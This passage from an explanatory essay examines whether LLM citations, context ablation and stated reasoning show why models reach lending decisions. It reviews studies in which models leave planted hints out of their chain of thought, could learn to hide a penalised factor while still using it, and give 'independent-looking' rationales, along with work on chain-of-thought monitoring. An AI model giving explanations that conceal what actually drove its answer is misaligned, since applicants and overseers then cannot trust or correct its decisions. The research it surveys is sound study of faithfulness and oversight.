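All four agents did worse on numerical claims, which made up about four-fifths of the total. Gemini's reports also scored highest of the four for overall quality, so a well-argued report can still have poor citations. These were 2025 products, and the current versions may do better.

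*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) examined more closely how models get numbers wrong. It tested ten small models, each able to run on a single consumer graphics card, on 1,000 questions about 90 filings by 45 large American companies. The correct answers came from the companies' own machine-readable tags. For each question, the models were given three pages and had to return the figure, its scale, the page number and an exact quotation containing the figure. A program then checked that the page was one of the three provided, that the quotation appeared on it and that the quotation contained the figure.

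The best model answered 83% of the answerable questions correctly with evidence that passed the checks, and the worst answered 17%. Between 16 and 167 answers per 1,000 were wrong but still passed every check. In the basic setup, 57% of these errors had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, such as thousands instead of millions. Another 30% used a figure from the wrong period or column of the right line, and the rest were about the wrong item.

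For one question, the model had to find Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the first nine months of 2025. It quoted the correct line, which contains four figures, but answered −2,874 instead of 3,145, the figure in the next column. A loan officer could face the same problem if a memo took the applicant's debt payments from last year's column. The citation would lead to the right line, and the officer would have to read the column headings to see the mistake.

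Giving the models a second try after a failed check raised accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points, but it never reduced the number of wrong answers that passed. It significantly increased that number for four models, because a model can pass the check by finding a line that happens to contain its wrong figure. Letting models reason at length before answering significantly reduced these errors for four of the five ranked models that could do it. Nandula suggests making models also quote the column heading and the statement of units. This seems a sensible requirement for credit memos, although nobody has yet shown how many errors it would catch.

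Larger models make fewer mistakes per claim, but a memo contains so many claims that it can still contain a mistake. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 memos about 30 companies, using only official documents. They split the memos into 77,272 claims and automatically checked these, rather than any citations, against the same documents. For every agent, the documents contradicted fewer than 2% of the claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

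A memo with many claims can be likely to contain an error even when each claim is rarely wrong. If each claim independently has a probability p of being wrong, a memo with n claims has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of containing at least one error. With a 1% error rate and 50 claims, this is about 40%. Real errors aren't independent, however. For Codex, OpenAI's agent, the formula gives 68%, but only 37% of its memos had an error because the errors clustered, with about three in each affected memo.

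When an investment practitioner read some of the memos closely, the errors fell into four groups:

- **Time:** presenting a later event as an established fact
- **Unit:** giving a figure the wrong size or sign
- **Context:** taking a value from a neighbouring row of a table
- **Concept:** confusing two measures, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow

Codex also wrongly stated in 132 cases that a company hadn't disclosed a figure. For example, a memo on Home Depot listed comparable sales growth as undisclosed, although the earnings release gave an increase of 0.8%. Citations would hardly help with this kind of error, because a reader has no citation to check for a figure that is supposedly missing.

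The true error rates could be higher than 2%, because the automatic checker left 5% to 11% of claims unresolved and confirmed only part of many others. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of a sample of 200 contradictions, but the paper's results for claims labelled "verified" are still blank.

### Did the model rely on the source?

A cited source can support a claim that the model did not draw from it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes correct citations, where the source supports the statement, from faithful ones, where the statement causally depends on the source. A model may generate an answer from what it learned in training and then cite a document that happens to agree. The paper calls this post-rationalization.

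An officer who only wants to know whether the applicant paid late twice needs a document that supports the claim, whether or not the model relied on it. The model's reliance matters when someone asks what its advice was based on. In the United States, for instance, the separate notice under FCRA depends on whether a refusal was based even partly on a credit report. A memo that cites only bank statements could conceal the model's reliance on the report.

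Context ablation tests for this. The bank removes a document or passage from the prompt and measures how much less likely the model is to produce the same text. If C is the full set of documents, Q the question, R the model's response and s the removed source, the effect is:

drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without s, Q)

Suppose the memo states that the applicant made two late payments and cites her bank statements, which do show both. With invented probabilities for that sentence, the test might look like this:

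| Document removed | Probability of the sentence | Drop (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | None |
| Credit report | 0.03 | 3.00 |
| Bank statements | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Payslips | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The citation is correct, but the model got the information almost entirely from the credit report.

Removing one source at a time is slow when each sentence counts as a source. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a faster method. It removes random groups of sentences and measures how likely the original response is without them. Like LIME, it then fits a formula to the results, and each sentence's weight in the formula is its score. The method favours formulas in which most weights are zero, because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

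Context ablation, which means removing parts of the model's input to see how its output changes, can reveal mistakes that ordinary citations miss. If the model misreads a line about a loan, no passage supports its statement, but removing the misread line will still change the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore treat finding the sources that caused a statement as a separate task from finding those that support it.

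Removing sources one at a time can be misleading when they repeat the same fact. If the credit report and the bank statements both list the late payments, the model may write the same sentence when either is missing, which would suggest that neither matters. ContextCite sometimes removes both, which helps, but a linear formula can't fully capture a case in which either source is enough. The method also needs the model's probability of producing a particular text, which many closed services don't provide. A bank using such a service could only generate the memo again without the document and check whether the sentence still appears.

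Khan and Bhuyan tested reliance by trying to make a model switch its citation to a different source. They asked a model with about seven billion weights who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It correctly named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied four words of its answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

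The planted words moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% of claims on a fourth set based on other web pages. Three models that developers had trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better overall. The experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but probably not one of seven or more.

None of the questions were about finance, and larger models may be less prone to this error. Still, it seems likely to matter in a credit file, because monthly bank statements repeat nearly the same lines. A model that picks citations by matching words could easily cite the March statement for a payment the applicant missed in April.

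Removing a passage doesn't always show whether the model used it. If the model learned a fact in training and a document also contains it, the model may give the same answer without the document, whichever source it used the first time. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that assessing faithfulness requires looking inside the model. It identifies the components that influence citations through activation patching, which means replacing some of the model's internal numbers with those from another run and observing what changes. A bank that rents a closed model can't do this because it has no access to those numbers.

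### Tracing an answer to the training data

Citations and context ablation cover only the documents in the prompt, but an LLM can also draw on its training data. S&P Global (2026) warns that general-purpose chatbots may do this even when users specify the sources. The company sells a competing product, but the warning is plausible. In a credit memo, the chatbot might include an outdated figure for the applicant's employer that isn't in the file.

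Training data attribution tries to identify the training texts that most influenced an output. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adjusts a model slightly towards a text it has generated, and slightly away from it. The method then measures how these adjustments affect the model's ability to predict each training sample. The samples whose predictions change most are the most likely to have influenced the text. The paper tests the method on models with known training data, and describes the general problem as open.

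Users can seldom do any of this, because they would need the weights to adjust the model and the training texts to test them, and most financial firms rent models whose developers disclose neither. If a developer releases the weights but keeps the training data private, users can adjust the model but still can't test the texts. *OLMoTrace* (2025) traces outputs back to trillions of training tokens, which requires access to those tokens. Even with full access, according to *DebugLM* (2026), existing methods take a lot of computation and give only approximate results. The results also become unstable when developers train a model in several stages, as they usually do with modern LLMs.

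### From a supported fact to a refusal

Suppose a memo on the applicant correctly cites a source for every fact. It links the figure for her debt payments, 46% of her income, to her payslip and loan statements, and it links her two late payments and three-year credit history to her credit report. The memo then recommends refusing the loan. That recommendation has no source, because no document in the file states that the lender should turn her down.

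The model could cite the lender's credit policy, which might advise caution when debt payments exceed 40% of income. That would make the recommendation look better supported, but being cautious doesn't have to mean refusing the loan, and the policy would contain that line whether or not the model had applied it. Every citation in the memo could be correct and the officer still wouldn't know if the short credit history had decided the case.

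The bank could apply context ablation to the recommendation itself by removing the documents about her debts and checking whether "refuse" becomes less likely. This amounts to feature attribution and carries the same risk that the model reacts to the gap in the file.

Citations help the applicant mainly by letting someone catch factual mistakes. If one of the loan statements belongs to another customer with the same name, the officer can discover this by opening the link, and the corrected figure may change the decision. But if the 46% is right, the link won't show why it was too high or whether 40% would have been acceptable.

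## Does a model's stated reasoning reveal why it answered as it did?

A loan officer who wants to know why 46% was too high can ask the model, which will nearly always give a fluent reply. Asking takes very little computation and works on any model, whereas SHAP can take hundreds of reruns. The officer still needs to know whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the refusal.

### Before the answer, after it, or in summary

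When an LLM produces a token, its input includes everything it has already written. Suppose the model writes "1,380 ÷ 3,000 = 0.46, above the policy's 40%" and then "refuse". The calculation was part of the input when the model produced the refusal, so it could have affected the result. Researchers call reasoning written out before an answer a chain of thought, and reasoning models write especially long ones.

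If the officer asks "why?" after the model has written "refuse", the reply is a self-explanation and can't have affected the refusal. The model writes it from the application, its own answer and what it has learned about how people justify refusals. The explanation may be accurate, but nothing in this process guarantees that.

Some providers hide the chain of thought and show a summary of it. The officer may then miss a factor that influenced the answer, because either the chain of thought or the summary can omit it. The summary may also be missing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found up to 80% of reasoning summaries missing in tests on long simulated cyberattacks. Summaries may be missing less often for short loan queries, but a bank that wants to keep them as records should count how many it receives.

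### What training rewards

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct answers. Suppose a model attempts the same case twice and correctly predicts both times that a borrower will default. The borrower's short credit history was the deciding factor each time, but only one chain of thought gives it as the reason, while the other gives debt. Both attempts earn the same reward, so training does not favour the accurate explanation.

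Rewarding a model for responses that people like has a similar weakness. Raters can tell whether a reason sounds sensible, but not whether it influenced the model. They expect a refusal to mention debt and late payments, so a model can earn their approval by citing these regardless of what influenced its answer.

Rewarding better-looking reasoning could make this worse. If a lender trained a model with a penalty for mentioning an applicant's age in its chain of thought, the model might learn to leave age out of the text while still using it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) advises developers, all else equal, not to train reasoning to "look nice". OpenAI similarly tries to avoid strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

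### Planting a hint

To test whether a chain of thought leaves out something that influenced the answer, researchers need to know at least one such influence, so they add one themselves. For example, a lender could add a line to an application saying that the branch manager expects the applicant to default. If the model approves her without the line and refuses her with it, the line changed the decision. If the chain of thought for the refusal discusses only her debts, it is unfaithful because it omits the line's influence.

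Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that the models picked up the pattern and favoured the first option on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons.

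Those models predated today's reasoning models, whose stated reasoning might have been more faithful. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, tested this with six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than faithful ones, so length is a poor sign of faithfulness. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) taught models to exploit hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

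In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint only reordered the options and rarely worked. The other five led models to switch to the wrong answer 10,276 times. Two automatic judges then assessed whether the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint.

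| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, stricter judge | Acknowledged, looser judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data tags list this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
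| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The looser judge accepted any reasoning that contained telltale phrases such as "professor said", and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the professor hint, the two judges' results differ by 43 percentage points on the same texts. Presumably much of the reasoning mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds. A credit memo could likewise mention the branch manager's opinion and then argue for the decision on other grounds, and a reader would have to decide whether that counts as disclosure.

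By the stricter measure, the models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Size hardly predicted the result. Two models with 32 billion weights scored 56.3% and 81.0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double its 2025 result. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. The rates therefore depend on the test, and none of them measures the faithfulness of reasoning models in general. But even the best model failed to mention the hint in about one in ten of the answers that the hint influenced.

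Models also seem more likely to mention an influence that looks improper than one that looks ordinary. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Most influences on a credit decision look ordinary, so a model may be less likely to mention them.

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the hidden reasoning in about 87.5% of Young's influenced cases and in the final answer in 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, it appeared in the reasoning in 93% of cases and never in the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found a similar gap in 10,506 influenced cases. Only the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of them, and neither the reasoning nor the answer did in 11.8%. A bank that received only the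 final answer would therefore have seen no acknowledgment of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases.

There is a statistical difficulty with all such tests. A model's answers vary, so a changed answer may owe nothing to the hint. Guan and colleagues therefore run each version of a question 30 times. Suppose a model refuses the applicant in 30% of runs without the manager's opinion and in 60% with it:

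effect of the hint = 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30

minimum share of refusals due to the hint = 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 50%

At least half of the refusals that follow the manager's opinion are due to it, but nobody can tell which ones. So a bank can measure how often its model's reasoning leaves out an influence without knowing whether a particular refusal letter is false.

Hint tests also detect only influences that a model fails to mention, not factors it mentions that had no influence. A mention of a Stanford professor in the reasoning for a physics question is informative because the professor is irrelevant to the physics. But credit history is relevant to every loan assessment, so a model may discuss it whether or not it affected the answer.

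### Changing the reasoning

In a different test, researchers change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Suppose a model writes that debt payments are 46% of income, that the policy advises caution above 40%, and that the loan is therefore too risky. A tester could delete everything after the first step, or replace 46% with 26%, and let the model continue. If it still refuses the loan, the written steps probably didn't determine the refusal.

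In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested how much Claude models' stated reasoning affected their answers. According to Young, they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it, and found that its effect varied substantially from task to task. A vendor's result on mathematics is therefore little evidence of whether a model's reasoning affects its answers about credit files.

An unchanged answer isn't conclusive, because the model still has the application as input. It may use the correct figure from the file instead of the 26% in the reasoning, without saying so. A changed answer is better evidence, but it shows only that the reasoning text affected the answer, not that the text included every factor. The short credit history could have influenced both the reasoning and the refusal without appearing in either. The tester must also be able to edit the reasoning and restart the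 model from that point, which a service that hides the reasoning doesn't allow.

### Predicting the next answer

A true explanation of a model's answer should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) based a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave short descriptions of people to 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would soon leave. Each model gave an answer and an explanation.

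Five other models then predicted its answer about a second person who differed in one or two features. They did this with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%. A gain of 100% would mean explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean they made the predictions less accurate.

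Over 7,000 pairs of cases, every model's explanations helped predict its behavior. The gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. The result held when the researchers used chains of thought instead of explanations written for the user. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) ran a similar comparison in which both people and models made the predictions, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive too.

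This is the best evidence that stated reasons contain real information, and it comes from ordinary cases rather than tests with planted hints. Hint tests can measure only models that fall for the hints, and Mayne and colleagues argue that the best models do so less and less often.

The gains are also modest. Even the best explanations left about two-thirds of the wrong predictions uncorrected. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be fully predicted. Gemma 3 27B's explanations scored 34.9%, while the researchers estimated that perfect knowledge of its usual answers would score 91.0%.

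Some explanations were misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve and kill the men. Someone who read only the first explanation would have formed a plausible but wrong idea of how the model decides.

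In the income task, models gave misleading explanations more often when education or occupation changed, while race, sex and age made little difference. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly struggled to put their use of relevant facts into words. If so, a lender shouldn't limit its checks to protected characteristics.

The second person in each pair came from real data, which keeps the cases realistic but doesn't isolate a cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for causes directly. Their software finds odd behaviour in a model's ordinary answers, has another model propose explanations, and tests each by editing the prompt and rerunning it. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Gemma 3 27B misread what a short piece of code did. When the software renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred only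 once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had misled the model.

An investigation like this costs roughly $1 to $2, so a bank could afford one for a disputed refusal. Karvonen and colleagues also ran the software on reasoning models and found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible chain of thought.

### When the steps carry the work

There is a good argument that some reasoning has to be informative. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row. To go further, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, like a person doing long division on paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that any long enough series of steps must pass through the chain of thought at some point, but adds that people won't necessarily be able to understand what the model writes.

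Stated reasoning can also be useful without being complete. *Monitoring Monitorability* treats a chain of thought as only part of the model's computation and examines whether a reader can use it to detect particular things about the model's behaviour. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that skips "2 × 2 = 4" in a long multiplication. Anyone who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow the reasoning. OpenAI uses automatic monitors to check chains of thought for signs of misconduct, such as cheating on a task.

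A bank could similarly use a monitor to read thousands of chains of thought. It might find some that mention an applicant's nationality or contain a guess at an income the file doesn't give. Even if the monitor caught only half of such cases, the bank would learn that it had a problem. Stated reasoning is harder to rely on for a refusal letter, which has to be right about one applicant and include every principal reason.

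The argument from long reasoning is also weakest for simple decisions. If a model can weigh three facts about an applicant without writing anything, its decision may not depend on the steps it writes. Models are becoming able to do more without written steps. The AISI measured the difficulty, in minutes, of mathematics problems that models could solve 50% of the time without them. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 3.6-minute problems and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, managed 30.9-minute ones. The AISI cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score, but the error would have to be very large to explain an eightfold gap.

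Astra's reasoning is also less informative than Sol's. OpenAI found that it was shorter, was more often empty or nearly empty, and often left out evidence that a monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned for longer. But on one set of health questions, adding a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning in training, so avoiding such pressure may not be enough to keep reasoning informative.

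Astra's final answers to those same health questions cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. In Young's tests, though, the reasoning was far more revealing than the answer. A bank therefore can't assume that the hidden reasoning is always more revealing, and would do best to keep both.

### Can a model report on its own workings?

A model's explanation of its own answer would deserve more trust if the model could observe the internal process that produced the answer. Researchers call this privileged access: the model has information about itself that an outsider with the same record of its behaviour lacks. Without it, a model explaining its own refusal can only guess at the reason from that record, as an outsider would.

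*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets out conditions for a genuine report of an internal state. The report must be accurate and must change if the state changes. The model must also have registered the state before putting it into words, and can't have inferred it by reading its own earlier output. A model that calls itself a language model because it learned to say so from its training data would not meet these conditions, although the statement is true.

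To test for this, researchers leave the prompt alone but add a pattern representing some concept to the model's internal numbers, then ask the model whether it notices anything. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes these experiments as showing that models can detect and identify such concepts. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found evidence that altering the internal state causes the change in the report. So models have some capacity for introspection, but noticing an artificial disturbance is very different from knowing that a three-year credit history tipped a decision. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* notes that models' reports about themselves are often inaccurate.

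On ordinary decisions, a model's own explanation appears to have only a small advantage over another model's. Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model outside its family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations scored higher in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, but the outside explanations achieved most of the same gain. Self-explanations are apparently useful largely because of good guesswork that any capable model could do.

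Karvonen and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and, in a separate run, each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the wider evidence mixed. In one study it covers, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another, a model's judgements about grammar tracked its internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

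Training can improve self-reports even without privileged access, because a model can learn how it tends to behave. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring explanations by how well an outside judge can use them to predict the model's behaviour. This would reward truth more directly than scoring them by a rater's approval. But success in one setting may not carry over to another. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method that improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but by 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions.

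After training on thousands of tested edits, models became much better at judging whether a given edit would change their answer, even on kinds of prompt they hadn't trained on. They roughly matched Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that read the same conversation. But a lender could find this out more reliably by making the edit and checking the answer. The lender needs the model to state the cause without being given an edit to judge, and training for that had mixed results. A large model improved from 59% to 68% at attributing its answers to planted hints, but a small one didn't improve. In other cases, the new explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

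*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that during training, accurate self-reports lagged far behind good decisions, then appeared quite suddenly. If lending models develop the same way, a model could predict defaults accurately long before its explanations became accurate, so validators would have to test the two separately.

### Reading a stated reason

When the model writes that it refused the applicant because of debt payments at 46% of income and two late payments, the loan officer can check the file to see whether the figures are right and the credit policy to see whether they are grounds for refusal. The bank can also check how the model treated similar applicants. If it approved twenty other people with the same debts and late payments, those two facts can't be the whole explanation. If the stated reason fails any of these checks, the officer has grounds to reopen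 the case.

If a model's chain of thought includes an improper reason, such as speculation about the applicant's nationality, the bank should investigate, even though that reason might not have affected the answer.

A factor's absence from the stated reasoning is much weaker evidence than its mention. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models can appear faithful while leaving out key factors. Suppose an applicant's postcode decides 200 of a bank's 1,000 refusals, and the reasoning mentions it in 70% of those 200 cases and in no others. The reasoning then leaves out the postcode in 860 refusals, including 60, or 7%, that the postcode decided. If the bank sees only final answers, and these mention the postcode in 29% of the 200 cases, the postcode decided about 15% of the refusals that don't mention it. The mention rates come roughly from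 Young's hint tests and could be quite different for loans. An officer who reads that debt and late payments were the reasons still has to change the credit history and run the model again to find out whether that history mattered.

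## How do stated reasons hold up on financial decisions?

The tests with planted hints mostly used multiple-choice questions, which are not much like loan files. A handful of studies have instead asked LLMs to explain predictions about borrowers and companies. Several compare the explanations with SHAP's estimates of each feature's influence. Agreement is generally poor, but most of the models were small, all date from 2025 or earlier, and some of the disagreement probably comes from how the researchers asked for explanations.

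### How well the models predict

In their October 2025 study, AlMarri and colleagues compared three LLMs with LightGBM on about 79,200 LendingClub loans. They scored each model by ROC-AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen repaid loan as safer than a randomly chosen unpaid one. A perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.73 |
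| Gemma 2 9B | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.61 |
| LightGBM and Gemma combined | 0.70 |

LightGBM was trained on more than 300,000 other loans, while the LLMs were given no examples. The comparison is fair for a bank with years of loan records, but a new lender couldn't train LightGBM this way. The researchers also removed the borrower's job title and address, which an LLM might have used better than LightGBM.

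However, much of the LLMs' score may come from LendingClub's own rating of each loan's risk, called its grade. Of the ten features whose SHAP values the study lists, the grade had the most influence on all three LLMs. A model that used only the grade would sort the loans reasonably well.

Interest rates also affected the models' predictions in opposite ways. A higher rate raised LightGBM's predicted chance of repayment and lowered the LLMs'. The LLMs' pattern is easier to defend to a customer, since lenders charge risky borrowers more, but LightGBM was more accurate. LightGBM may have learned the opposite pattern because the loan's sub-grade already reflected the risk.

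The same group extended the work in December. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, tested four models with three to nine billion weights on three tasks:

- **Bankruptcy:** which of 7,027 Polish companies would fail within a year (ROC-AUC 0.52 to 0.64)
- **Loan repayment:** the LendingClub task again (0.59 to 0.67)
- **Licences:** which of 23,001 licensed finance employees in Hong Kong would not have their licence renewed in the next month (0.43 to 0.60)

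Two models scored below 0.5 on licences, so reversing their predictions would have improved them.

On loan tables like these, none of the LLMs would qualify for the waiver that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues proposed for opaque models that perform clearly better. Newer models may well predict better, but a lender would have to show that on its own data.

### Asking a model about its features

In the December study, AlMarri and colleagues first gave each model the details of one company, borrower or employee and asked for a probability. In separate prompts, they named a single feature and asked whether its impact on the task would be positive, negative or neutral. In one version of these prompts, they also asked for a brief explanation.

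They then used SHAP values from 250 cases per task to work out how each feature affected the model's predictions. They counted a feature's impact as positive if its SHAP values tended to rise with the feature (a correlation above 0.1), negative if the correlation was below −0.1, and neutral otherwise. The table shows how many features each model got right when it also had to explain its answer.

| Model | Bankruptcy (20 features) | Loan repayment (12) | Licences (15) | Average of the three rates |
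|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 13 | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 7 | 8 | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 4 | 7 | 5 | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 6 | 3 | 5 | 29% |

A model that picked among the three answers at random would get about 16 of the 47 features right. Gemma got 27, which is clearly better. Llama got 21, Mistral 16 and Qwen 14, scores that guessing could explain.

Without the request for an explanation, the averages ranged from 25% to 50%. Asking for one raised every model's average, which the paper calls a consistent improvement, but it lowered agreement in four of the 12 combinations of model and task. With so few features, one answer changes a result by at least five percentage points, so I wouldn't conclude much from either pattern.

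The October study made this comparison for only two features, the loan's sub-grade and the borrower's debt relative to income. All three LLMs answered that more debt makes repayment less likely. Their SHAP values mostly agreed, but high debt seemed to raise Gemma's estimated chance of repayment. A model like that could cite debt payments at 46% of income as a reason for refusing the applicant when the figure had counted in her favour.

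### What a mismatch with SHAP proves

SHAP values are estimates, so a mismatch with them doesn't prove the model's explanation is false. AlMarri and colleagues used only four random orders of the features and five reference cases, and they acknowledge that different reference cases might give different values. Even with so few, they needed about 440 model calls per borrower and about 1.3 million across all the models and tasks.

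But estimation error is unlikely to explain all the disagreement. The models' explanations often conflicted with SHAP even on each model's three most influential features, whose direction should be the easiest to estimate. SHAP values are also evidence of how a model behaves, because they come from rerunning that same model on altered inputs.

The wording of the question seems a bigger problem. The prompt was about a feature's impact "on the classification task" and didn't mention the model's own predictions. A model could correctly answer that heavy debt makes borrowers more likely to default, even if its own predictions didn't follow that rule. That would make it a poor predictor, but it wouldn't have misreported its reasons, because the question wasn't about them.

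The word "positive" is also ambiguous. In the bankruptcy task, the positive outcome was going bankrupt. A model asked about profit might answer "positive" because profit is good for a company, when the expected answer was "negative" because profit makes bankruptcy less likely. In the two bankruptcy examples the study plots in detail, the model answered "positive" although its SHAP values fell sharply as the feature rose, which is what this misreading would produce. In the loan task, where the positive outcome was also the good one, Llama's and Mistral's answers each matched SHAP on 58% of features, compared with 30% and 20% respectively in the bankruptcy task.

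AlMarri and colleagues instead think that words in the features' names, such as "profit" and "cash", shape the answers, and they suggest replacing the names with neutral labels. Both explanations could be right. Asking the model "Does a higher value raise or lower your estimate of bankruptcy?" would remove the ambiguity without extra work.

Even a better-worded question of this kind would be about a feature's effect in general. A refusal letter has to explain one decision, and the same feature can help one applicant and hurt another.

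### Explaining another model's decision

A cautious lender might keep a conventional model for the decision and use an LLM only to write up the reasons. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk*, using LendingClub loans made between 2007 and 2011. They trained two scoring models, a logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted into a probability) and XGBoost, which builds decision trees much as LightGBM does. The LLMs were GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all much larger than the models in AlMarri's studies.

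When the researchers gave the LLMs the scoring model's ranking of its 24 features and told them to copy it, the LLMs made one mistake in 3,000 attempts. Claude changed "Past 2 Years" to "Past 2 Months" in the name of a feature that counts missed payments. This is reassuring about copying, but it doesn't show whether an LLM would stick to the ranking when writing a letter in ordinary prose.

The researchers then withheld the ranking. They gave the LLMs the borrower's details and the predicted probability of default, and asked which four features had contributed most. In some runs, the prompt included two worked examples with the correct answers. The table shows what share of the true top four each LLM named, averaged over about 500 borrowers.

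| LLM | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 19.9% | 51.5% | 21.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.4% | 41.5% | 23.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 18.2% | 10.2% | 20.4% |

Claude and Gemini did worse than chance on the logistic regression, since picking four of the 24 features at random would score 16.7%. Claude's list contained none of the true top four in 381 of 500 cases (76%), while random lists would miss all four only 46% of the time. The LLMs presumably relied on general ideas about what matters in lending, and the logistic regression worked differently.

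Estimation error can't explain the logistic regression result, because each feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by the borrower's value for that feature, which needs no sampling. For XGBoost, the researchers used SHAP.

The LLMs were describing a model they had no access to, not explaining their own decisions, so their poor results are unsurprising. A loan officer makes the same request by pasting an application into a chatbot and asking why the bank's scoring system refused it, and the chatbot will return a sensible-looking list of reasons. Under Regulation B, a lender that sent out such a list would probably be giving false reasons. A lender that has the real ranking of reasons should include it in the prompt.

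### False facts and contradictory logic

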